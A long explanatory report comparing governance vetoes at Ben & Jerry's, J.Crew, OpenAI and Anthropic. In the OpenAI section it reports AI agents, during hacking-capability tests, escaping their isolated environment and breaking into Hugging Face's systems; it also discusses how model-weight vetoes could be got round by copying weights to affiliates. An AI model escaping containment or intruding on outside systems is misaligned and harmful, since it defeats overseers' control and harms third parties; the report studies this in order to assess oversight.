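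The settlement's terms appear in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the company's independent directors. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair. An amendment added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. The board therefore obtained money and a restatement of its existing rights, but not the return of the trademark.

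### The chief executive and the board

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza, including a call for a ceasefire, and had threatened to dismantle the board. They later alleged that it had also blocked a post criticising Donald Trump, which Ben & Jerry's had planned for his second inauguration. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), said its contract allowed everything it did.

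In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it would replace the chief executive, Dave Stever. The directors said that they had four days to respond, though Unilever had been considering the change for months, and that a senior executive had earlier told Stever, "You need to fix your board." Unilever said that Stever resigned voluntarily. The merger agreement required Conopco to consult the directors but then let it do as it liked. This power over the appointment also weakened the board's other rights, because the board relied on the chief executive to build the mission into the business, and a chief executive who feared for the job had good reason to side with the parent.

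Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, on 6 December 2025 and kept a stake of just under 20%. Magnum had told investors that the special arrangements at Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within ten days of the separation, it adopted new rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by 23 January 2026 six of the board's eight members had gone, including those three. The two who stayed had links to Magnum or Unilever.

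The agreement said that Conopco "shall not otherwise remove" a director unless a majority of that director's own class asked for it in writing, and nobody had asked. Magnum answered that the directors had become "ineligible", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The agreement defines that word to cover only members of the 2000 board who had opposed the takeover, and the agreement contains no term limits. Magnum's case on the code of conduct looks stronger, because the agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code. The directors complained, however, that the new code would give Magnum control over their personal phones.

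The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, a former senior Unilever lawyer, on why the board's permanence set the 2000 deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." But a retroactive term limit on board members had almost exactly that effect.

### The August 2026 ruling and after

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' suit and part of an eighth. He found that, under the agreement's "plain meaning", neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He acknowledged that this was "in tension with" the clauses that gave the board its authority, but held that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's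 claims against Unilever* (2026).

The directors had warned that this reading would leave their rights dependent on Unilever policing itself, and that is a fair description of the result. Castel did not decide whether Unilever had respected the mission, because the people complaining had no right to ask him to.

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, which is consistent with the one part of the governance clause that lets individual directors sue. They can also sue over payments they say Unilever missed, including $2.5 million under the 2022 settlement. Castel made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. The directors had opposed this, arguing that Unilever had negotiated and broken the agreements before assigning its liabilities to others.

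Days later Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte, with experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen argued that the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave it the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors may turn out to be independent-minded, but the merger agreement left the choice of successors to the independent directors, whose seats Magnum's new rules had emptied.

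In September Magnum brought counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behaviour and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers called this character assassination over her support for Palestinian rights, and said Unilever executives had previously denounced the same allegations as slander. Mittal has a separate defamation suit in San Francisco. If Magnum proves its claims, the case will also show that outsiders cannot easily remove a bad member from a board that chooses its own successors.

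The foundation joined the directors' suit in March 2026, as The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports. It had received more than $68 million over 24 years. The merger agreement guaranteed annual contributions for only ten years, after which the company could stop them if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reports that the foundation plans to close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls this account a "mischaracterization". The lawsuit was continuing at the start of December 2026. Ben & Jerry's sales grew by about 9% in the first nine months of the year, so the dispute has not obviously hurt the business.

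### How a loan agreement protects lenders

Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, J.Crew's lenders had a clear right to sue and the money to do it. A company that borrows heavily usually pledges its assets as collateral, which the lenders can seize and sell if it fails to repay. Collateral is worth little if the borrower can give it away first, so the loan agreement also includes covenants, promises that limit what the borrower may do until the loan is repaid. Common covenants restrict new debt, asset sales, payments to shareholders and investments in other businesses.

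A covenant works much like a veto, because a borrower that wants to do something forbidden must ask the lenders, and a majority of them by value can usually agree. Covenants also have exceptions, known as baskets, which let the borrower do a limited amount of a forbidden thing without asking. How far a subsidiary is bound depends on its type:

- Guarantors follow the covenants, promise to repay the loan and pledge their own assets.
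- Some restricted subsidiaries follow the covenants but do not guarantee the loan. Many of these are foreign companies.
- Unrestricted subsidiaries do neither, and can borrow from somebody else against whatever they own.

Unrestricted subsidiaries have ordinary uses. For example, a retailer might want a joint venture to raise its own money, and the retailer's lenders might prefer not to be exposed to the venture's losses. Lenders therefore accept unrestricted subsidiaries and rely on the investment covenant to limit how much value goes into them.

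### The J.Crew transfer

The private equity firms TPG and Leonard Green bought J.Crew in 2011 for about $3 billion. In 2014 the company refinanced its main loan, borrowing about $1.57 billion due in 2021. A holding company that owned J.Crew also owed more than $500 million on notes due in 2019. The noteholders ranked behind the lenders because the holding company owned little except its shares in J.Crew. J.Crew's sales were falling, and it needed to offer the noteholders something better than a claim on those shares.

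1. In December 2016 a guarantor that owned the trademarks transferred a 72.04% interest in the American ones to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. J.Crew valued the interest at $250 million, which implies about $347 million for the whole. The Cayman company was restricted but not a guarantor. One basket allowed $150 million of investment in such companies, and a general basket allowed another $100 million. The odd percentage was the share that exactly filled both.
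2. The Cayman company passed the interest to a new unrestricted subsidiary. A further exception let a restricted subsidiary that was not a guarantor make any investment that it financed with an investment it had itself received. This exception had no cap, and lawyers came to call it the trapdoor.
3. The lenders' claim on the interest fell away, because the trademarks had left the guarantors through transactions that J.Crew said the agreement permitted.
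4. In July 2017 the new owner of the trademarks issued about $250 million of notes secured on them. Most of the holding company's noteholders accepted these, along with shares in J.Crew's parent, in exchange for their old notes.

J.Crew's shops looked the same throughout, because the company licensed its name back from the new subsidiary. But investors who had ranked behind the lenders now had first claim on the brand.

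The lenders' agent objected, and J.Crew asked a New York court to declare the transfer valid. Before any trial, lenders holding about 88% of the loan accepted a settlement in which J.Crew repaid roughly $150 million of it and moved the rest of the American trademarks. Some of the other lenders sued, but a court dismissed most of their claims. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, and its lenders took most of the company in exchange for canceling its debt to them.

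The transfer gave J.Crew about three more years, which its owners could defend as a fair chance to recover. The lenders complained that they had priced the loan on the assumption that the brand was part of their security. The two baskets that J.Crew filled were ordinary clauses with stated limits, and the trapdoor probably existed to let a corporate group move cash through its foreign companies. Few lenders are likely to have read these clauses together as permission to remove the company's most valuable asset.

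### Blockers and the ways round them

Lenders responded with clauses known as J.Crew blockers, and some also deleted the trapdoor provision. A typical blocker forbids the borrower to transfer material intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. Stronger versions also ban exclusive licences to such a subsidiary, stop the borrower from reclassifying a subsidiary that already owns the property as unrestricted, and cap total investment in unrestricted subsidiaries across all baskets.

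Borrowers then used routes that a narrow blocker did not cover. In 2018 the pet supplies chain PetSmart gave its parent company 20% of the online retailer Chewy and put another 16.5% in an unrestricted subsidiary. Chewy had guaranteed PetSmart's loan, but the agreement released any guarantor that PetSmart no longer wholly owned. A clause about intellectual property would not have stopped this, because PetSmart transferred shares. In 2022 the healthcare company Envision moved most of its surgery-centre business to unrestricted subsidiaries and borrowed against it.

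In 2024 the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a restricted subsidiary that had not guaranteed Pluralsight's loan. The subsidiary then borrowed about $50 million from Pluralsight's owner, Vista Equity Partners. A blocker that names only unrestricted subsidiaries does not apply to such a transfer.

In 2020 the cosmetics company Revlon wanted to move several brands beyond the reach of its existing lenders and needed a majority of them to agree. When opponents came close to a majority, Revlon arranged a new $65 million credit line with supportive lenders, whose votes counted towards the total. The earlier lenders kept the same contractual right, but they no longer had enough votes to refuse.

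Blockers are worth having because each new clause has made the next transfer more awkward and expensive. Lenders who dislike the terms can also charge more interest or refuse to lend. A public body that gets only one chance to write a veto cannot correct it later, as lenders can in their next loan.

### The shared mechanism

Both contracts tied their protections to a specific person, company or act. The Ben & Jerry's board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark, so the parent company sold the Israeli rights itself. The board could also block the removal of its members, so Magnum changed the rules on who could be a member. J.Crew's lenders had a claim on property that belonged to guarantors, so the company moved the trademarks to an entity that was not a guarantor.

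In each case the owner could point to a permission that the other side had accepted. General promises of good faith therefore did not settle much. Unilever's agreement included several, and the parties still argued mainly over who had primary responsibility for what. A narrow definition can do as much damage as a vague one, as the J.Crew blockers showed. A contract that protects an asset wherever it goes and whoever moves it is harder to circumvent than one that lists forbidden transfers.

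The protected side lost for different reasons in the two cases. J.Crew's lenders could go to court, but most of them settled because they wanted only money. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted particular decisions, could not get an injunction in time, and then found that they could not sue to enforce most of their contractual rights.

### How far this applies to model weights

Model weights, like trademarks, are intangible and can change hands without any visible change in the business. J.Crew's shops stayed open after it transferred its brand, and an AI developer could likewise keep selling the same chatbot while a sister company owned the model behind it. The sister company would license the model back to the developer, just as the brand was licensed back to J.Crew.

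The value limits in loan agreements would work badly for model weights. J.Crew's baskets were measured in dollars, and an appraiser can estimate what a clothing brand earns. Weights rarely have a market price, and even a known price wouldn't measure the risk of misuse that worries a public body, since an older model of little commercial value might still help somebody build a weapon.

The larger difference is that weights can be copied. A trademark is valuable because its owner can stop others from using it, and a court can restore that position by ordering the trademark returned. A court could not do the same for weights once somebody else had a copy. J.Crew's lenders could see that the trademarks had left the guarantors, but a developer that sent a copy of its weights to an affiliate would still have the original, and neither its ownership nor the lenders' claim on it would change. A veto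 written like a J.Crew blocker, which depends on who owns the asset, would not prevent this, so a veto over weights would also have to cover copies and access.

The Israeli sale is a slightly closer parallel, because Ben & Jerry's kept its name everywhere else while Zinger used a version of it in one territory. But the legal division of rights and the different packaging kept the two businesses separate. Nothing similar would confine a second copy of a model to one country or use.

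## OpenAI: a nonprofit's control through a restructuring

OpenAI already has a public-interest veto in its charter. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, must approve certain major decisions and can halt the release of a model. Most of the vetoes described so far began when a state sold a company or approved its sale. OpenAI began as a charity and took on investors later, so the argument has been about how much control the charity could give up. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to limit how much it gave up.

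### The 2019 structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder, put in $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

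The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Investors could earn only a capped multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest ones, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, which the nonprofit reserved the right to govern.

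OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive whenever it chose, which is more power than any golden share gives its holder. British ministers, for example, could outvote Britoil's other shareholders only when somebody tried to take control of the company.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, explaining only that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

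Three days later Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

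The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but its decision was reversed without a court case because what made OpenAI valuable could move elsewhere. The staff could resign, and Microsoft already had a licence to the technology and owned the computers OpenAI used, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI without buying it. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

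The directors could have refused to back down. The *New York Times* reported that one of them, Helen Toner, told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the company's staff would then have built the same kind of models at Microsoft, with no charity in control.

The board also made mistakes unrelated to the structure. It gave the staff almost no evidence and had no lasting successor ready. A dismissal with better reasons might have held, but a chief executive whose staff will follow him to a well-equipped rival can resist even a board with good reasons.

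### Charity law as a source of veto rights

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would lose control of the company but keep a stake and spend money on health care, education and science.

An ordinary parent company could have made that change by itself, but a charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general can sue them if they don't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over OpenAI because it held charitable assets in the state. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

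Neither had a formal veto over the plan. They could object and, if OpenAI went ahead, sue. That was probably enough, since few investors would want shares in a company whose structure a court might undo.

Opponents urged the attorneys general to act. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, argued in *An Open Letter* in April 2025 that giving up control would breach the special duty the nonprofit's directors owed to its beneficiaries. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta the same month. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

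By then OpenAI had changed its plan. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Not For Private Gain objected that directors of the new company would no longer have a primary duty to the mission. The attorneys general negotiated for another five months, and the final terms partly met that objection.

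### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

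The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the three structures.

| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company through its own board | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, approves listed decisions, can halt releases |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
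| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, by press reports, and all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26% and the warrant, with no caps on investors' profits |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the Foundation's safety powers |

The Foundation's control does not depend on its 26%. It comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation holds and which works much like a golden share. Class N gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's agreement with the nonprofit, also lists the decisions that need the Foundation's written approval:

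- changing the company's governance guidelines
- changing the mission in its charter
- agreeing to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which usually means a merger or sale of the company, or selling material assets of the group
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares with a vote on electing directors, apart from some Class B shares
- changing the charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that would particularly harm the Class N holder.

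The wording about mergers closes a route that Delaware courts have otherwise left open.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee holds the power over models. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. The committee can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Delaware's default rule for public benefit corporations would have let them balance the two.

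### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings obtained about 20 commitments in return for not objecting, some of which covered the powers above. OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, maintain a majority of independent directors and publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and Bonta can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense.

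The timing is better than under the Belgian golden shares because the Foundation has to wait, whereas the Belgian company could go ahead while the minister was still deciding. But the minister could oppose a sale directly, while Bonta would have to persuade a judge in San Francisco, where his agreement requires the case to be heard.

### The holder's independence

The weakest part of the arrangement is the overlap between the two boards. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. If the company agreed to a sale, the same people would decide, as the Foundation's directors, whether to approve it. The agreement's remedy is annual training on their two sets of duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

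The attorneys general required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is willing to disagree with the company, but two directors had joined both the Foundation's board and the company's in July, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both.

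*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, also describes financial conflicts of interest. It cites court documents showing that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with Bonta.

The Foundation has its own financial interest. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and its warrant pays out only if the company grows quickly. Halting a profitable model would cost the Foundation money it could otherwise give away, whereas a British minister with a £1 share lost nothing by blocking a takeover.

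### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

The committee's approval right over safety decisions rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors found a similar contract nearly useless because only the company could sue to enforce it, and the company's owner controlled the company. At OpenAI the Foundation controls the company, which is a better arrangement for enforcement, but most of the Foundation directors who would decide whether to sue are also directors of the company.

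Here, though, the attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that this would cover directors who, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. No court has tested that view, and a judge might hesitate to overrule directors on a technical question. Many of the promises in Bonta's agreement concern the company's conduct, but the agreement is with the Foundation, so he would probably have to enforce some of them through the Foundation. The agreement gives members of the public no rights.

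Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The Foundation's board could still give up its Class N shares, and with them its control, because the agreement leaves that decision to the board. The list of events that require 21 days' notice doesn't mention giving up the shares, although doing so would probably count as a change of control. The Foundation must also tell Bonta in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period for these.

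OpenAI could narrow the veto without changing any document. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the charter does not define "safety and security". Neither the contract with the committee nor the 2024 board resolution that set out its powers is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run or only the release of a finished model.

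The approval rights also leave out some routes that defeated earlier vetoes. Licensing model weights to a partner is not obviously a "sale of material assets", and a copy sent to a subsidiary would stay inside the group. Microsoft already has extensive rights, which no longer exclude AGI. It gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Staff can also still resign, as they threatened to in 2023.

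### What a public listing would change

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not settled the timing, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In August, its finance chief told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

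A listing would not by itself remove the Class N shares, and new investors would buy knowing that they could not choose the directors, but they could help dismiss them. The company's charter lets holders of two-thirds of the shares dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation holds its original 26%, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote together to dismiss a director it supported. Issuing new shares would weaken that protection by reducing the Foundation's percentage. The Foundation could also sell its stake while keeping Class N, and holders of two-thirds of the shares could then dismiss directors without its support.

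The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own candidates, but they could make directors more reluctant to delay a valuable product. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers, including the committee's contractual rights, would survive a listing. It has also asked for an assurance that the stake OpenAI has offered the federal government would not come out of the Foundation's shares.

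### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning into a business. He wanted a court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had come without conditions and so had created no trust for him to enforce.

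After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026). As in the Moelis case, the claims failed because of delay, and neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported.

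The verdict left the attorneys general as the main enforcers of OpenAI's charitable duties. Bonta and Jennings had already accepted the new structure, although Bonta relied on the accuracy of OpenAI's information and reserved his rights.

### The committee in practice

The trial also produced the best evidence that the veto works. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model's release twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted, so the veto was not tested against a company determined to release a model. The public does not know which models he meant, and the delays may have happened before the recapitalisation, because the committee already existed then.

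A harder test came in summer 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". They paused testing after the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July and resumed on 7 July. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public.

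A power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's wider authority over development might have prevented it if someone had told its members about the earlier escapes. Whether anyone did is not public. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

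California responded faster than OpenAI's governance structure did. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. An attorney general could probably make the same claim against a developer that no charity controls.

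### A veto preserved, or control exchanged for equity?

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. He has a strong case when the concessions are compared with the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with money but no power over models, and the attorneys general with little say in the company afterwards.

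Critics compare the same outcome with the 2019 structure and see it as a retreat. The nonprofit used to run the whole business for its mission, but now the mission takes priority only on safety and security. In return, the nonprofit's reported equity share rose from about 2% to 26%. The public cannot judge whether this was a fair exchange, because the nonprofit also gave up its claim to profits above the caps, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps in force at the time.

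Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim, and the board did try to do so in November 2023. That attempt failed, which also makes the 2019 structure a generous standard for comparison, because the nonprofit had lost much of its practical control two years before it gave up formal control.

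Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation exchanged a broad power that it could not use in a crisis for a narrower one with firmer legal backing and oversight by two state attorneys general. The narrower power is a real veto, and a better one than critics allow, but most of the people who hold it are also directors of the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer its questions about how the Foundation would stay independent. The attorneys general accepted only two directors who serve solely on the Foundation's board. Insisting on a majority would probably have strengthened the veto more than any further addition to the list of protected decisions.

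## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an outside body that is more separate from its board than OpenAI's is, but has weaker powers. The OpenAI Foundation must approve a sale of OpenAI and can halt a model's release, though most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but has no vote of its own on a sale or a release. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its seven founders now hold a majority of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide.

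### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, after a large funding round, and changed its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds. Anthropic's announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

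The trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose matches the one in Anthropic's charter, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Someone must be able to sue if the trustees neglect that purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, its founding agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public has no such right, so if the trustees became too compliant, only the company they are meant to watch and those shareholders could sue.

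By October 2026 four of the five trustee seats had occupants, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the middle of 2026.
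- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.

The membership has changed quickly. Of the first five trustees, only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, one of those who left, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic introduced as an expert in law and international affairs, had also left by October.

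### One share, four directors

Anthropic's 2023 design phased in the trust's power, so that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The steps depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the trust would get its majority within four years regardless. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter, quotes one trigger as $6 billion in total funds raised. Press estimates put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024.

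The board has since grown to seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how the charter divided the seats before the listing. Holders of common shares elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected the other four.

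By April 2026 the trust had filled all its seats. That month Anthropic announced the trust's appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, and Jay Kreps, a software executive. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust's appointees therefore made up a majority of the directors in office for only about a month.

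With all four of its directors present, the trust's side could win a contested vote four to three, but the empty seat meant the same vote would tie at three to three. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

The trust also can't tell the directors it elects how to vote, because they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. The trustees have influence because they can remove a director who disappoints them, but they would have to find a replacement willing to take a different view.

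### Notice without a veto

Morley and colleagues say the trust is entitled to advance notice of certain key actions, and loops gives two examples from the charter as it stood in October 2026. Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model and before a majority of its shares changed hands.

Neither duty lets the trust block the plan. The trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace them before the vote. The OpenAI Foundation can withhold its own consent, and the Belgian energy minister could oppose a pipeline sale directly, but Anthropic's trustees can stop the plan only if the board meets before it is carried out.

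*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that the trust can stop company decisions, which is right only if it means through the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post on thesythesis.ai, adds that the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, the trustees could check what managers tell them, but they still could not act on the findings themselves.

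The notice about models is the more unusual of the two, because most of the vetoes in earlier cases protected shares, factories or airports. A duty that applies to the model itself also avoids the weakness of J.Crew's loan agreement, whose protections applied to the owner rather than the asset. How much the duty covers depends on what counts as a transfer. The trust would hear about the transactions that matter most if a copy on a partner's servers counts, but if only a change of ownership counts, Anthropic could hand over a copy without telling the trustees.

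### What the 2026 listing added

The listing gave Anthropic five classes of common stock. Its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), calls the arrangement "novel".

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
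| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares give their holders almost no say, unlike OpenAI's shares of the same name, which give the OpenAI Foundation control.

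Class F is in effect a golden share for the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan before the listing. The share's 50.1% covers general matters such as shareholder resolutions and the election of directors the trust does not choose, and issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

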